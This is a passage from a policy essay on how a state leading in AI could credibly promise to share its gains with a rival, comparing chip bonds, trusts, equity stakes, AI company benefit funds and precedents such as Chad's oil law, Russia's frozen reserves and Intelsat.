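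Chips also meet the other requirements of a bond quite well. Their value tends to rise and fall with the importance of AI, so they are less likely than cash to become too small a loss to matter. If they had locks that only the leader could open, the host would gain little by seizing them, but the leader would still lose them. Even a rival might then be able to host them.

The proposal also has weaknesses. A $628 billion bond would be close to what the five largest data centre companies expected to spend on equipment and buildings in their 2026 financial years, so roughly a year of their building would have to happen abroad. The leader would also have to keep sending new chips as the old ones went out of date, and it could quietly stop as it grew stronger.

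The leader could also use the chips to prepare the act that the bond is meant to prevent. It could train a model or design a weapon on them, copy the result home, and then break its promise. Losing the chips would then hurt the leader only as much as it still needed them, and a leader with plenty of chips at home, or with AI that was good at designing and building new ones, might not need them for long.

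Hosting the chips would also give the host country leverage over the leader. It could threaten to switch them off unless the leader paid more or changed its policy on an unrelated issue. Foreign spies and saboteurs might find the chips easier to reach there than at home. These risks make a government less likely to agree to place enough chips abroad for the bond to matter.

Patell and Guest's alternative is to keep the deposit for a fixed period after the leader's AI reaches an agreed level of ability. The leader would probably leave the rival alone during that period, and the rival could use the time to catch up or negotiate a more lasting settlement. This is a more modest aim, and in the example it works only if the rival can regain enough strength before the period ends. If the rival's chance of winning stayed at 0.2, it would be in the same position as with the bond that the holder returned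 after five years.

### Replacing the holder with a machine

If no country can be relied on to stand up to the leader, the two sides might do without a human holder. Patell and Guest describe mechanisms that would lock or destroy some of the leader's most important assets automatically if it launched a first strike, such as a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres. The mechanism would work like an escrow holder, with those assets as the deposit.

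They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant told the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the penalty was the default, it could take effect without anyone's agreement. Under a similar rule for a bond, a leader could not save its deposit just by delaying a decision or frightening the holder into doing nothing.

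An automatic penalty is dangerous if the evidence is wrong. An adversary that faked the signs of a first strike could switch off the leader's defences. A way to override the mechanism would help prevent this, but a dominant leader could also use it to escape the penalty. The leader might also build new weapons or AI systems that the mechanism does not cover, although this would take time and money.

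Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up so much control over its assets, and they do not claim that it should. They expect such measures to become realistic only if the danger of a preventive attack looks much greater than it does now. By then there might be little time to build the mechanism and convince the rival that it works.

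## Trusts and gifts that cannot be taken back

Unlike escrow, a trust does not require anyone to judge, after the power shift, whether the leader has kept its word. The giver transfers assets to trustees, who become the legal owners and must use them for the people (the beneficiaries) or purposes named in the trust document. These assets have already left the giver, whereas money in escrow usually belongs to the depositor until the agreed event happens. The beneficiaries do not have to meet any conditions to receive support from the trust.

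This changes what happens when the person in charge is frightened or slow. An escrow holder that does nothing may let a deadline pass, as Libya's did. Trustees who carry on as usual keep paying the beneficiaries, so the leader has to act to stop them.

But a leader that has given the money away can't lose it by misbehaving, so a trust restrains the leader no more than a cash payment would.

For a trust to prevent an attack, the rival must also expect to lose the money by attacking. In the running example, the leader might put the shortfall of 6.28 into a trust for the rival, but as with cash, the rival could attack anyway if it expected to keep the money. A clause cutting off an attacker would solve this, but someone would then have to decide who attacked, which would turn the trust back into escrow. Without such a clause, the leader has to count on other governments to freeze an attacker's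 property.

### How a giver can undo its own gift

A gift is irrevocable if the giver cannot lawfully cancel it. In many American states the giver can cancel a trust unless the document says it is irrevocable, while under English law the giver cannot cancel it unless the document allows it. A power to amend the document can be just as dangerous as a power to cancel the trust, because the giver could use it to change who benefits.

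Even an irrevocable trust can often be ended by agreement. Many American states let the giver and all the beneficiaries end one together, and in English law adult beneficiaries who together own everything in the trust can end it without the giver's consent. This is harmless in a family, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to frighten the rival into agreeing to end the trust.

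The giver can also keep control through the trustees, by choosing them, dismissing them or letting them decide who gets paid and when. A rival would want trustees whom the leader cannot replace, a fixed schedule of payments, and assets whose value the leader does not control. If a trust holds only one company's shares, that company's managers can reduce the trust's value.

A giver can get around a safeguard without abolishing it, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The board later became expensive for Unilever. Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and boycotts followed in 2021. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the boycotts. Unilever eventually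 spun off its whole ice cream business, so the board could no longer impose costs on it. An AI company could similarly move its best models into a new firm and leave the trust holding shares in the old one.

### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

When the giver is a state, it also makes the law that protects the gift. Even if a legislature declares a trust irrevocable, a later one can repeal the declaration. This is a basic principle of both British and American government, and a good one, because it stops one generation of politicians from governing the next.

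Courts still treat a finished transfer differently from a promise. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a huge area of land to companies that had bribed most of the members who voted for the sale. Voters removed them from office, and the new legislature cancelled the sale the next year. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court agreed that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next, but ruled that Georgia could not take back land that innocent buyers now owned. The ruling relied on a constitutional clause that restricts the states but not Congress.

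The federal government's own promises have fared worse. Some of its bonds from the First World War promised repayment in gold, and in 1933 Congress cancelled all such promises. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress had no right to break its word to the government's bondholders. But it found that the bondholder who sued had lost nothing he could claim for, so he received no compensation.

A government can also take away a gift's value without confiscating it. American law exempts foreign governments from tax on most dividends and interest they earn in the United States, and Congress could end the exemption. If a later law taxed the trust's payments at 30 percent, the leader in the running example would have to put in 8.97 for the rival to receive 6.28. Sanctions work faster, since an American president can freeze foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Courts have generally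 not required compensation for a freeze.

A treaty adds an obligation to other countries, and a domestic vote does not remove that obligation. In American courts, however, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. A president can also withdraw from many treaties, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that limited missile defences.

International courts cannot force a great power to pay. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States had already rejected the court's authority in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped the claim in 1991 without receiving any compensation.

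### Chad's oil law

Chad's experience is a test of how long a law can keep money reserved for its purpose after the government that passed it grows stronger. In the late 1990s, Chad needed a pipeline through Cameroon to export its oil. The World Bank lent only a small part of the project's cost of about $4 billion, but the oil companies wanted the Bank involved as protection against political trouble.

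The Bank made its support conditional on assurance that the oil money would help the poor, and in January 1999 Chad's parliament passed a law on how to spend it. The oil companies would pay royalties and dividends into an account in London. A tenth would go into a savings fund for future generations, and most of the rest would go to areas such as health, education and infrastructure. A committee that included members from outside the government would approve the spending.

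From the start, the law covered only the three original oil fields and left out the taxes that the companies paid on their profits.

Oil began to flow in 2003. In December 2005, facing rebels and short of cash, Chad's government had parliament amend the law to abolish the savings fund, add security to the list of priorities and roughly double the share the government could spend freely. The World Bank suspended $124 million in loans in January 2006, and the account in London froze. Chad threatened to stop the flow of oil. The two sides reached a compromise that year, but in September 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's pipeline loans early and the Bank ended its support for the project.

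The law failed for the reason Powell's model would predict. While Chad needed the pipeline, it was weak and the Bank could insist on terms. Once the pipeline existed and oil prices had risen, Chad could do without the Bank. Keeping the money abroad gave the Bank a way to retaliate, which probably won it the 2006 compromise, but the Bank still could not make the government spend the money on schools.

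Chad's case is less discouraging for an AI leader because the money always belonged to Chad's government, and the law only governed how it spent its own income. If the money had gone into a trust with foreign trustees, changing Chadian law might not have been enough to get it back.

### Russia's frozen reserves

Foreign custody puts assets beyond the authority of the leader's legislature but exposes them to the host country's government. Russia's central bank kept much of its reserves in Western currencies and institutions. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of them. About €210 billion is in the European Union (EU), according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026), and most of that is held by Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors.

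Russia still legally owns the reserves, but governments have stopped it from using them, and since 2024 the EU has sent most of the profits that Euroclear earns on them to Ukraine. In late 2025, EU leaders considered using the reserves, not only the profits, to support a loan to Ukraine. Belgium resisted because it feared huge financial consequences that other members would not share. The Brussels Times' *EU: No visible appetite to reopen Russian assets issue* (2026) reports that the leaders shelved the idea and agreed on a conventional €90 billion loan.

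The freeze used to lapse every six months unless every member state voted to renew it, but in December 2025 the EU made it open-ended. A Moscow court has ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear is suing Russia's central bank in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). The central bank has challenged the EU regulation that stops it from recovering the money, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

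The EU remains divided over whether to go further. The Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden asked in August 2026 to reopen the question (The Straits Times, *Four EU countries seek to reopen debate on Russian frozen assets*, 2026). In November, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that adding the reserves to talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). A summit on 27 November ended after 14 hours without agreement even on a new €45 billion loan (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026). Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, says members have agreed to keep the reserves frozen until Russia pays reparations to Ukraine (Lenta.ru, *Каллас раскрыла договоренность ЕС по российским активам*, 2026).

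A rival could draw two opposite lessons from this. European governments have not confiscated the reserves in nearly five years of war, even though Ukraine has been short of money and several of them have favoured confiscation. Ownership has been harder to undo than many people expected, partly because Belgium worried about lawsuits and its reputation as a safe place to keep money. But owning the reserves has been of little use to Russia, which cannot spend them.

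The freeze on Russia's money also followed an invasion. The leader in the running example needs roughly that response, since the gift keeps the peace only if the rival would lose the trust by attacking. But the rival would have to believe that the host would freeze its money after an attack and at no other time. Russia's experience makes it easy to believe that an attack would lead to a freeze, but does little to support the belief that nothing else would. Venezuela's experience is more worrying. In 2019 Britain recognised an opposition leader as Venezuela's president, and the Bank of England kept the country's gold from the government that was still running it.

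The leader could place the trust in a neutral country, or split it among several countries, so that no single government could freeze it all. But a leader strong enough to threaten an escrow holder could also threaten these governments, or pressure the trustees' banks, most of which need access to dollars.

### Paying out before the trust can fail

How much these dangers matter depends on how long the money stays in the trust. At the usual discount factor, a trust of 6.28 that pays out only its earnings, starting next year, pays about 0.33 a year forever, all of it after the power shift. The table compares this with a trust that pays out everything in five equal yearly instalments of 1.46. In both cases the payments stop for good if the leader or the host undoes the trust.

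| Chance each year that the trust fails | Value to the rival if it pays earnings forever | Value if it pays out over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 1 percent | 5.22 | 6.10 |
| 5 percent | 3.06 | 5.43 |
| 10 percent | 1.95 | 4.68 |

At a risk of 5 percent a year, a permanent trust is worth about half as much to the rival, and the leader would have to put in 12.9 to make up the loss. The five-year trust loses only about a seventh of its value. Most charitable endowments are permanent, so a leader that copied them would choose the arrangement worst for its rival.

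If the trust pays out faster, the rival gets money it can spend on weapons, and the leader loses any say over what the trust pays for. A trust that bought hospitals and power stations in the rival's country would avoid some of these problems. The assets would be on the rival's territory, where the leader could take them back only by force.

### When the government changes

A rival must also worry that the people who made the gift will lose power. Under Patell and Guest's condition, mentioned earlier, the rival holds back only if the chance of a turn to aggression is at most what it would lose by fighting now divided by what it would lose if exploited. If those losses are 10 and 100, the limit is 10 percent. If each presidential election had a 5 percent chance of producing an aggressive government, the rival would accept the risk from two elections (just under 10 percent) but not from three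 (about 14 percent). The condition applies when the commitment is too weak to deter the new government, since a large enough bond would restrain an aggressive leader too.

An irrevocable gift can raise the limit. Suppose the leader gives the rival a gift worth 10, which the rival would lose if it attacked or if the leader later exploited it. The limit would rise from 10 percent to 20/110, or about 18 percent. If the rival kept the gift even when exploited, the limit would be 20 percent. If it also kept the gift after attacking, the limit would stay at 10 percent, because it would have the gift whether or not it attacked. A gift of the first kind would have to be worth 80 to raise the limit to 50 percent.

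The gift does not make an aggressive government less likely. Patell and Guest suggest measures that might, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They list three recent bills to reform war powers, none of which became law. A new kind of weapon could easily escape such rules. The 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

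Covert operations are even harder to control. The president must normally report them to the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit the report to eight leading members of Congress, and can keep renewing that limit. Congress could tighten these rules, but a later Congress could loosen them again.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, include how to share benefits and promise non-aggression credibly among the questions that still need research (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher, 2025). They would prefer countries to build the ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use it. If that worked, no country would gain a decisive advantage, and there would be much less need for anyone to pay in advance. But the same rivals would have to agree to this plan too, and trust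 one another not to cheat.

A hard commitment to share, one that a dominant leader could not escape, is probably infeasible, because every legal protection for a gift depends on a court, a host government or a later legislature that the leader might be able to ignore. This objection applies less to money that the rival has already received and spent, and to leaders whose advantage is large but not overwhelming. Those leaders would still face some consequences for seizing a trust in Switzerland.

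### What AI companies have pledged

Current proposals for sharing AI wealth look a little like trusts, but they would benefit the public at home or causes the company chooses, not rivals.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The money might go to large donations to nonprofits or to direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

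The rising share is a sensible response to the worry that a sum that is large today will later seem small. If the 50 percent steps compound, a company that grew tenfold would pass five of them, and the fund could hold up to 15 percent. But the board decides whether to make each increase, so no beneficiary could insist on one.

The fund would also be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity to make switching between kinds of giving easier. That flexibility weakens the fund as a commitment. The owner of such a company can usually replace its managers and rewrite its rules, so Anthropic would still control the shares unless it adopted rules that bound it.

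On 21 October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee its proposed public benefit fund, which would hold 5 percent of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). By Anthropic's count, the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. Five days later, the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided and stockholders had yet to approve the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

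Anthropic has a trust, but its purpose is to help govern the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, which give the trustees a say in choosing directors but provide no income for anyone. The original terms also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. That may be reasonable for an experiment in running a company, but a rival state would not accept the same clause in a trust meant to protect its payment.

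OpenAI has proposed a 5 percent stake for a public fund in the United States, and Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward a bill that would also benefit the American public. Unlike a pledge, a law can bind companies that would never volunteer, but a later Congress can repeal it.

A fund for the public at home has a protection that a fund for a rival country would lack, because its beneficiaries can vote. Alaska's experience suggests that this protection is limited. The state saves part of its oil income in a fund whose capital the state constitution protects, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the constitution did not protect the dividend itself. The capital stayed intact and the payments continued, but politicians chose the amount each year.

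Size is also an obstacle. For a 5 percent stake to cover the $628 billion payment in the running example, the company would have to be worth about $12.6 trillion.

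## Equity stakes for rivals

An equity stake, a share in a company's ownership and profits, is an attractive way to pay a rival because its value rises with the company's success. The two sides therefore don't have to settle on a sum before anyone knows how much AI will earn. Five percent of the shares in a company worth $1 trillion today would not cover a payment of $628 billion, but they might one day if the company grows enough.

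### Why a share is easier to agree on

The rival in the running example needs another 6.61 next year, on top of this year's disputed income and the 5.6 that its remaining strength secures. A stake would have to supply that 6.61, about a third of the 20 that the disputed income will be worth next year.

The table shows what happens if the income jumps after this year and the winner of a war would keep the growth.

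| Disputed income in later years | Cash needed this year | Share of later income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 6.28 | 33.1 percent |
| 5 | 32.9 | 34.6 percent |
| 10 | 66.1 | 34.8 percent |

The cash payment grows more than tenfold, while the share hardly changes. A government that expects no growth and one that expects a tenfold boom could both accept a 35 percent share. They would still have to agree on how much stronger the leader will become. If the leader's chance of winning a war rose only to 0.6 instead of 0.8, a 15 percent share would be enough.

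Company profits may also be a poor measure of the leader's power. AI might give the leader powerful weapons while competition between AI companies keeps their profits low. The rival would then own shares worth little and face a much stronger opponent.

Unlike a cash payment, an equity stake loses value if the rival wrecks the company's data centres, and no escrow holder has to decide who was at fault. If the rival owned a third of the company, $100 billion of damage would cost it about $33 billion. That loss might prevent a marginal act of sabotage, but it would not stop a government that thought its survival was in danger.

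Most of the profits arrive after the power shift. The rival could avoid the wait by selling its shares early to private investors, who would then bear the risk that the leader mistreats shareholders. But after selling, the rival would no longer gain from the leader's success or lose money by harming the leader.

### Bostrom's proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that companies build AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, under safety rules that the host government sets. There could be one such company or several, in any capable country. His most detailed example is a single American firm he calls AGI Corp.

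AGI Corp would have several classes of shares. In the proposal's illustration, all pay profits, but a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. The company might sell the other two classes only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and give some Class C shares to founders. The American government could also offer the right to buy Class C shares in exchange for concessions, such as support for its export controls.

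Bostrom wants the company to encourage foreign governments, even strategic rivals, to buy shares too, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. He hopes this would give them an alternative to resentment and sabotage, and some say in what the company develops.

Bostrom does not expect equity stakes to end the race. He thinks that a country such as China might build its own AGI even if it owned a large share of the American company and trusted the United States to respect its shares, because the United States might still refuse to export the best systems. Ownership might make the rival's own project somewhat smaller or less urgent. He can imagine rivals stepping back from the race entirely if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked human extinction.

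He also considers whether broad ownership matters at all. If AI brings astronomical wealth, a tiny holding or a little charity might satisfy any material want. Part of his answer is that many people and governments care about their position relative to others. A rival that fears the leader's dominance clearly does, and a larger stake may do little to reassure it.

Bostrom relies on property rights because courts, companies and voters already understand them, whereas a new institution for AGI would be untested. Governments may still be tempted to seize such a valuable company, so he suggests additional protections. The host government could promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and put data centres in several countries,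 so that those countries could seize them if the United States broke its word.

His most unusual protection is a switch that other countries would control jointly. Each would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres in the United States, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. No country could shut them down alone, but a large enough group, such as two thirds of the key holders, could.

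The promises would not bind a dominant leader any better than the other laws and treaties discussed so far. The foreign data centres and the switch might, but the leader could build replacements at home, as it could for chips held abroad as a bond. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, which leaves open what would protect a rival's shares afterwards.

### An investment is not a gift

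A rival that buys shares at their market price gains nothing on average, because it pays what they are worth. The purchase may still be useful as insurance, because the shares pay most when AI succeeds, which is when the rival expects to be weakest. But to cover any of the shortfall, the leader must give shares away or sell them for less than they are worth.

An ordinary discount on shares would be far too small to give a rival $628 billion. Buyers in Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 paid $83 a share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7 percent higher. At that rate, the rival would have to buy about $8.8 trillion of shares.

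A gift of $628 billion would equal about 28 percent of the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is more than Bostrom's limit for one country. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that a funding round earlier this year valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (now Finance, 2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

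The American government does not own these shares, so it would have to buy them, presumably with borrowed money. It could instead make the companies issue new shares, but this would take value from their current owners, who would probably sue for compensation. Paying in shares therefore avoids borrowing only if the companies or their owners give the shares voluntarily.

### How large the stake would have to be

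The disputed income in the example differs from the profits of AI companies because it also covers things like territory and influence. The size of the stake the rival needs depends on how the two compare. The table assumes that a war would not give the rival any profits from outside the disputed income.

| AI companies' yearly profits after tax | Stake that supplies the missing 6.61 |
|---|---|
| One fifth of the disputed income | 165 percent, which is impossible |
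| Half | 66 percent |
| Equal | 33 percent |
| Twice | 17 percent |
| Five times | 7 percent |

If profits were a fifth of the disputed income, owning every AI company would be worth only 4, and the leader would still have to provide another 2.61 in some other way. With a 20 percent limit, a stake could provide the full amount only if profits were at least 1.65 times the disputed income. The stakes in the table are minimums because they assume that the leader leaves the rival all the savings from peace. If the rival expected to get only what it could win by fighting, it would need 8.61, or 43 percent of an industry whose profits equalled the disputed income.

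Current profits are far below these levels. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or roughly $8 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year in dispute in the example. Almost all the value of a stake comes from profits the companies have yet to make.

### How a stake can lose its value

A leader that wanted to keep those profits would not have to cancel the rival's shares openly.

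One method is to dilute the rival's stake by issuing new shares to other people. The stake keeps its value if the buyers pay full value for the shares. Suppose a company is worth 100 and the rival owns 20 percent. If the company doubles its shares and sells the new ones for 100, the rival owns 10 percent of a company worth 200, so its stake is still worth 20. If the company gives the new shares to insiders instead, the stake is worth only 10. A right to buy new shares on the same terms as everyone else would help protect the rival against cheap sales, but American companies do not have to offer it.

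Insiders can also move profits out of the company, which economists call tunnelling. For example, they can license its best model cheaply to another firm they own. In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replies that officials and charity managers abuse their positions too, so tunnelling counts against his model only if it is worse in companies. His reply is fair when comparing ways of running an AGI project, but it does not help a rival choosing between shares and cash.

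The government could take much of the value without dishonesty. As Bostrom notes, it is the main customer of American defence companies, and emergency laws let it put its own orders first and, in extreme cases, control prices. An AI company that supplied the government at cost might make the country extremely powerful while earning its shareholders very little.

Taxes are an even simpler way to reduce what a rival receives from its stake, and most of the revenue goes to the country where the company is based. In the same discussion, Bostrom accepts higher tax rates on enormous fortunes and says that only rates approaching 100 percent would be confiscatory. Rates well below that can still greatly reduce the rival's return. Suppose a company has profits of 100 and a 21 percent tax rate, and a rival owns a fifth of the shares. The rival's share of the after-tax profits is 15.8. If insiders divert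 half of the profits, the tax rate rises to 50 percent and new shares halve the rival's stake, its share falls to 2.5, a loss of 84 percent. Each of these steps could pass for ordinary business or politics.

Even well-meant measures can dilute a stake. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI's idea of a 5 percent public stake would apply to all the leading AI companies. If they issued new shares for it, every existing holder's percentage stake would shrink by about a twentieth.

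A government can also force foreigners to sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for security risks. In 2020 a Chinese company sold the dating app Grindr at the committee's insistence, for more than twice what it had paid. Unlike confiscation, a forced sale can bring a fair price, but a rival that had to sell just before an AI boom would still lose the growth that made the shares attractive.

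Congress can go further and force a sale. In 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The law treats an app as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from that country hold a stake of at least 20 percent, which is also the limit Bostrom suggests.

### Would other shareholders defend the bargain?

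Bostrom replies that broad ownership would give powerful people a reason to protect it. If politicians, rich families and pension savers in the United States owned shares in the same company as foreign investors, they would oppose measures that harmed shareholders. He compares this to multinational companies taking on prominent local families as partners in unstable countries to reduce the risk of confiscation.

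Owning shares alongside American investors protects a rival best against measures that hurt every shareholder, such as nationalisation or a special profits tax, but gives it little protection against measures aimed only at the rival. If the government cancelled a rival's 20 percent stake, everybody else's shares would be worth a quarter more, so American investors might lobby for the confiscation.

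Something like this happened to German companies in the United States during the First World War. The government seized the drug maker Bayer's American business and auctioned it in December 1918 to an American company for $5.3 million. It also sold thousands of German patents for about $270,000 to a foundation backed by the American chemical industry. The Supreme Court approved the patent sale in 1926. American chemical companies were among those who gained, though these wartime seizures show little about what would happen in peacetime.

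Investors would still worry that the government might confiscate their assets next. In the example, deterring confiscation would require it to cost the leader at least 6.61, or about $33 billion a year if the disputed income is $100 billion. If worried investors demanded an extra percentage point of return, they would have to do so on $3.3 trillion of new capital to impose that cost. That is about five years of spending by the five largest data centre companies at the 2026 rate. Higher financing costs are a substantial deterrent for an industry that depends on outside money, but the deterrent would weaken as AI companies became able to pay for their own growth, which could happen at about the time the leader became dominant.

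### Does shared ownership soften rivalry?

In theory, part-ownership gives a competitor less reason to race. Suppose the first company to build AGI will earn 10 and the second will earn 2, so winning is worth 8 more than losing. If the rival country owns all of its own company and 20 percent of the leader's, it gets 10.4 if its company wins and 4 if it loses, and the difference falls to 6.4. If the two countries instead swapped 20 percent stakes, the difference would be 4.8. The difference would disappear only if each owned half of the other's company.

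A swap also gives each side something to seize if the other cheats. The leader would still have to add a payment, because swapping equally valuable stakes transfers no net value.

Economists have studied overlapping ownership mostly among companies that have the same large investment funds as shareholders. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher on the average route than they would have been under separate ownership. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline evidence in 2022 and attributed the pattern to airlines' market shares, not their ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were consistent with companies ignoring their shareholders' other holdings. The effect on prices is disputed and may be zero.

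Research on countries is closer to the question. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer found in 2001 that states with more open and connected capital markets were less likely to fight each other. They thought this was partly because markets let governments show their resolve without fighting, since a leader can show that a threat is serious by making it even though it visibly scares off investors. A grant of shares to a hostile government would not obviously have that effect. Peace may also lead countries to invest in each other more, rather than the reverse.

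### Intelsat

The best precedent for sharing ownership of a strategic technology is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it worked.

The United States was well ahead in satellite communications and could have built a system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members put up capital, paid for their use of the satellites, and received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

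Votes depended on expected use. The United States began with a little over 60 percent, and the agreement limited the combined votes of later members to 17 percent, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But on 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so it needed the support of at least one European member. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

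The United States also agreed to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms, which took effect in 1973, limited the American vote to 40 percent and, after a transition, ended the American company's management of the system.

This looks like a leader that shared power and kept its promise to share more, but the balance of power was shifting away from the leader, the opposite of what is expected with AI. The promise was believable because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so that by the time the talks reopened, Europe would be in a stronger position and the United States would need its partners more. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if AI makes it more dominant.

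Intelsat also did not include the United States' main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's partners were allies who bought their shares, so nobody paid a rival to accept American leadership.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively adapts the model. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and eight other founding countries, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together own 15 percent. Other countries and companies could buy 23 percent in stages. The remaining 10 percent would be closer to a gift. It would go to countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves, with half divided equally and half by population.

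If every country qualified, China would get just under 1 percent as a gift. It could buy more, but shares bought at full price would not be a side payment. Votes would follow ownership, and the most important decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders would together own 67 percent, so they could outvote everyone else.

To stop the United States from taking over, half of the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding country could switch off all of them. Forethought encourages China to join, but not as a founder, so China could not switch them off itself and would have to trust America's allies to do so on its behalf.

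### Which states own shares now

Several governments already own parts of the leading American AI companies, but the main ones that have announced their investments are friendly to the United States. Abu Dhabi has the largest presence. Varghese reports that its investment company MGX has bought into Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and SpaceX, and that on 19 November MGX put its paper gain on Anthropic alone at about $20 billion. According to now Finance, a group of Emirati investors that includes MGX is likely to be the largest source of money in OpenAI's latest funding round.

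GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). A later GIC announcement (2026) lists Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, among the significant investors in the $65 billion round that followed. Qatar's state fund took part in both rounds and an earlier one, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

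These funds bought their shares, so MGX's gain is a return on a risky investment, not a concession. The shares also bring little control. At Anthropic, one special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the ordinary shares have the rest. That vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. Amazon and Google, which together own about 28 percent of the company, hold shares without a general vote. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

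Even this limited foreign ownership is controversial. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticises Anthropic for arguing that democracies must lead in AI while an authoritarian monarchy owns part of the company. A Chinese state stake would meet far stronger opposition. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based.

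A Chinese fund could still buy Anthropic's ordinary shares on the stock market. CFIUS generally does not review purchases of up to 10 percent by investors who want no influence or inside information. At a valuation of $965 billion, 10 percent would cost nearly $100 billion, and the United States could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves.

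## Windfall agreements signed before anyone is far ahead

A windfall agreement is a promise between rivals that whichever one wins the AI race will share the gains. If they sign it while either could still end up in front, both have a reason to agree. By contrast, when a country gives its rival shares in AI companies, both already know which one is ahead. A windfall agreement works like insurance, because the parties settle the terms before they know who will need them, and nobody pays until one of them wins.

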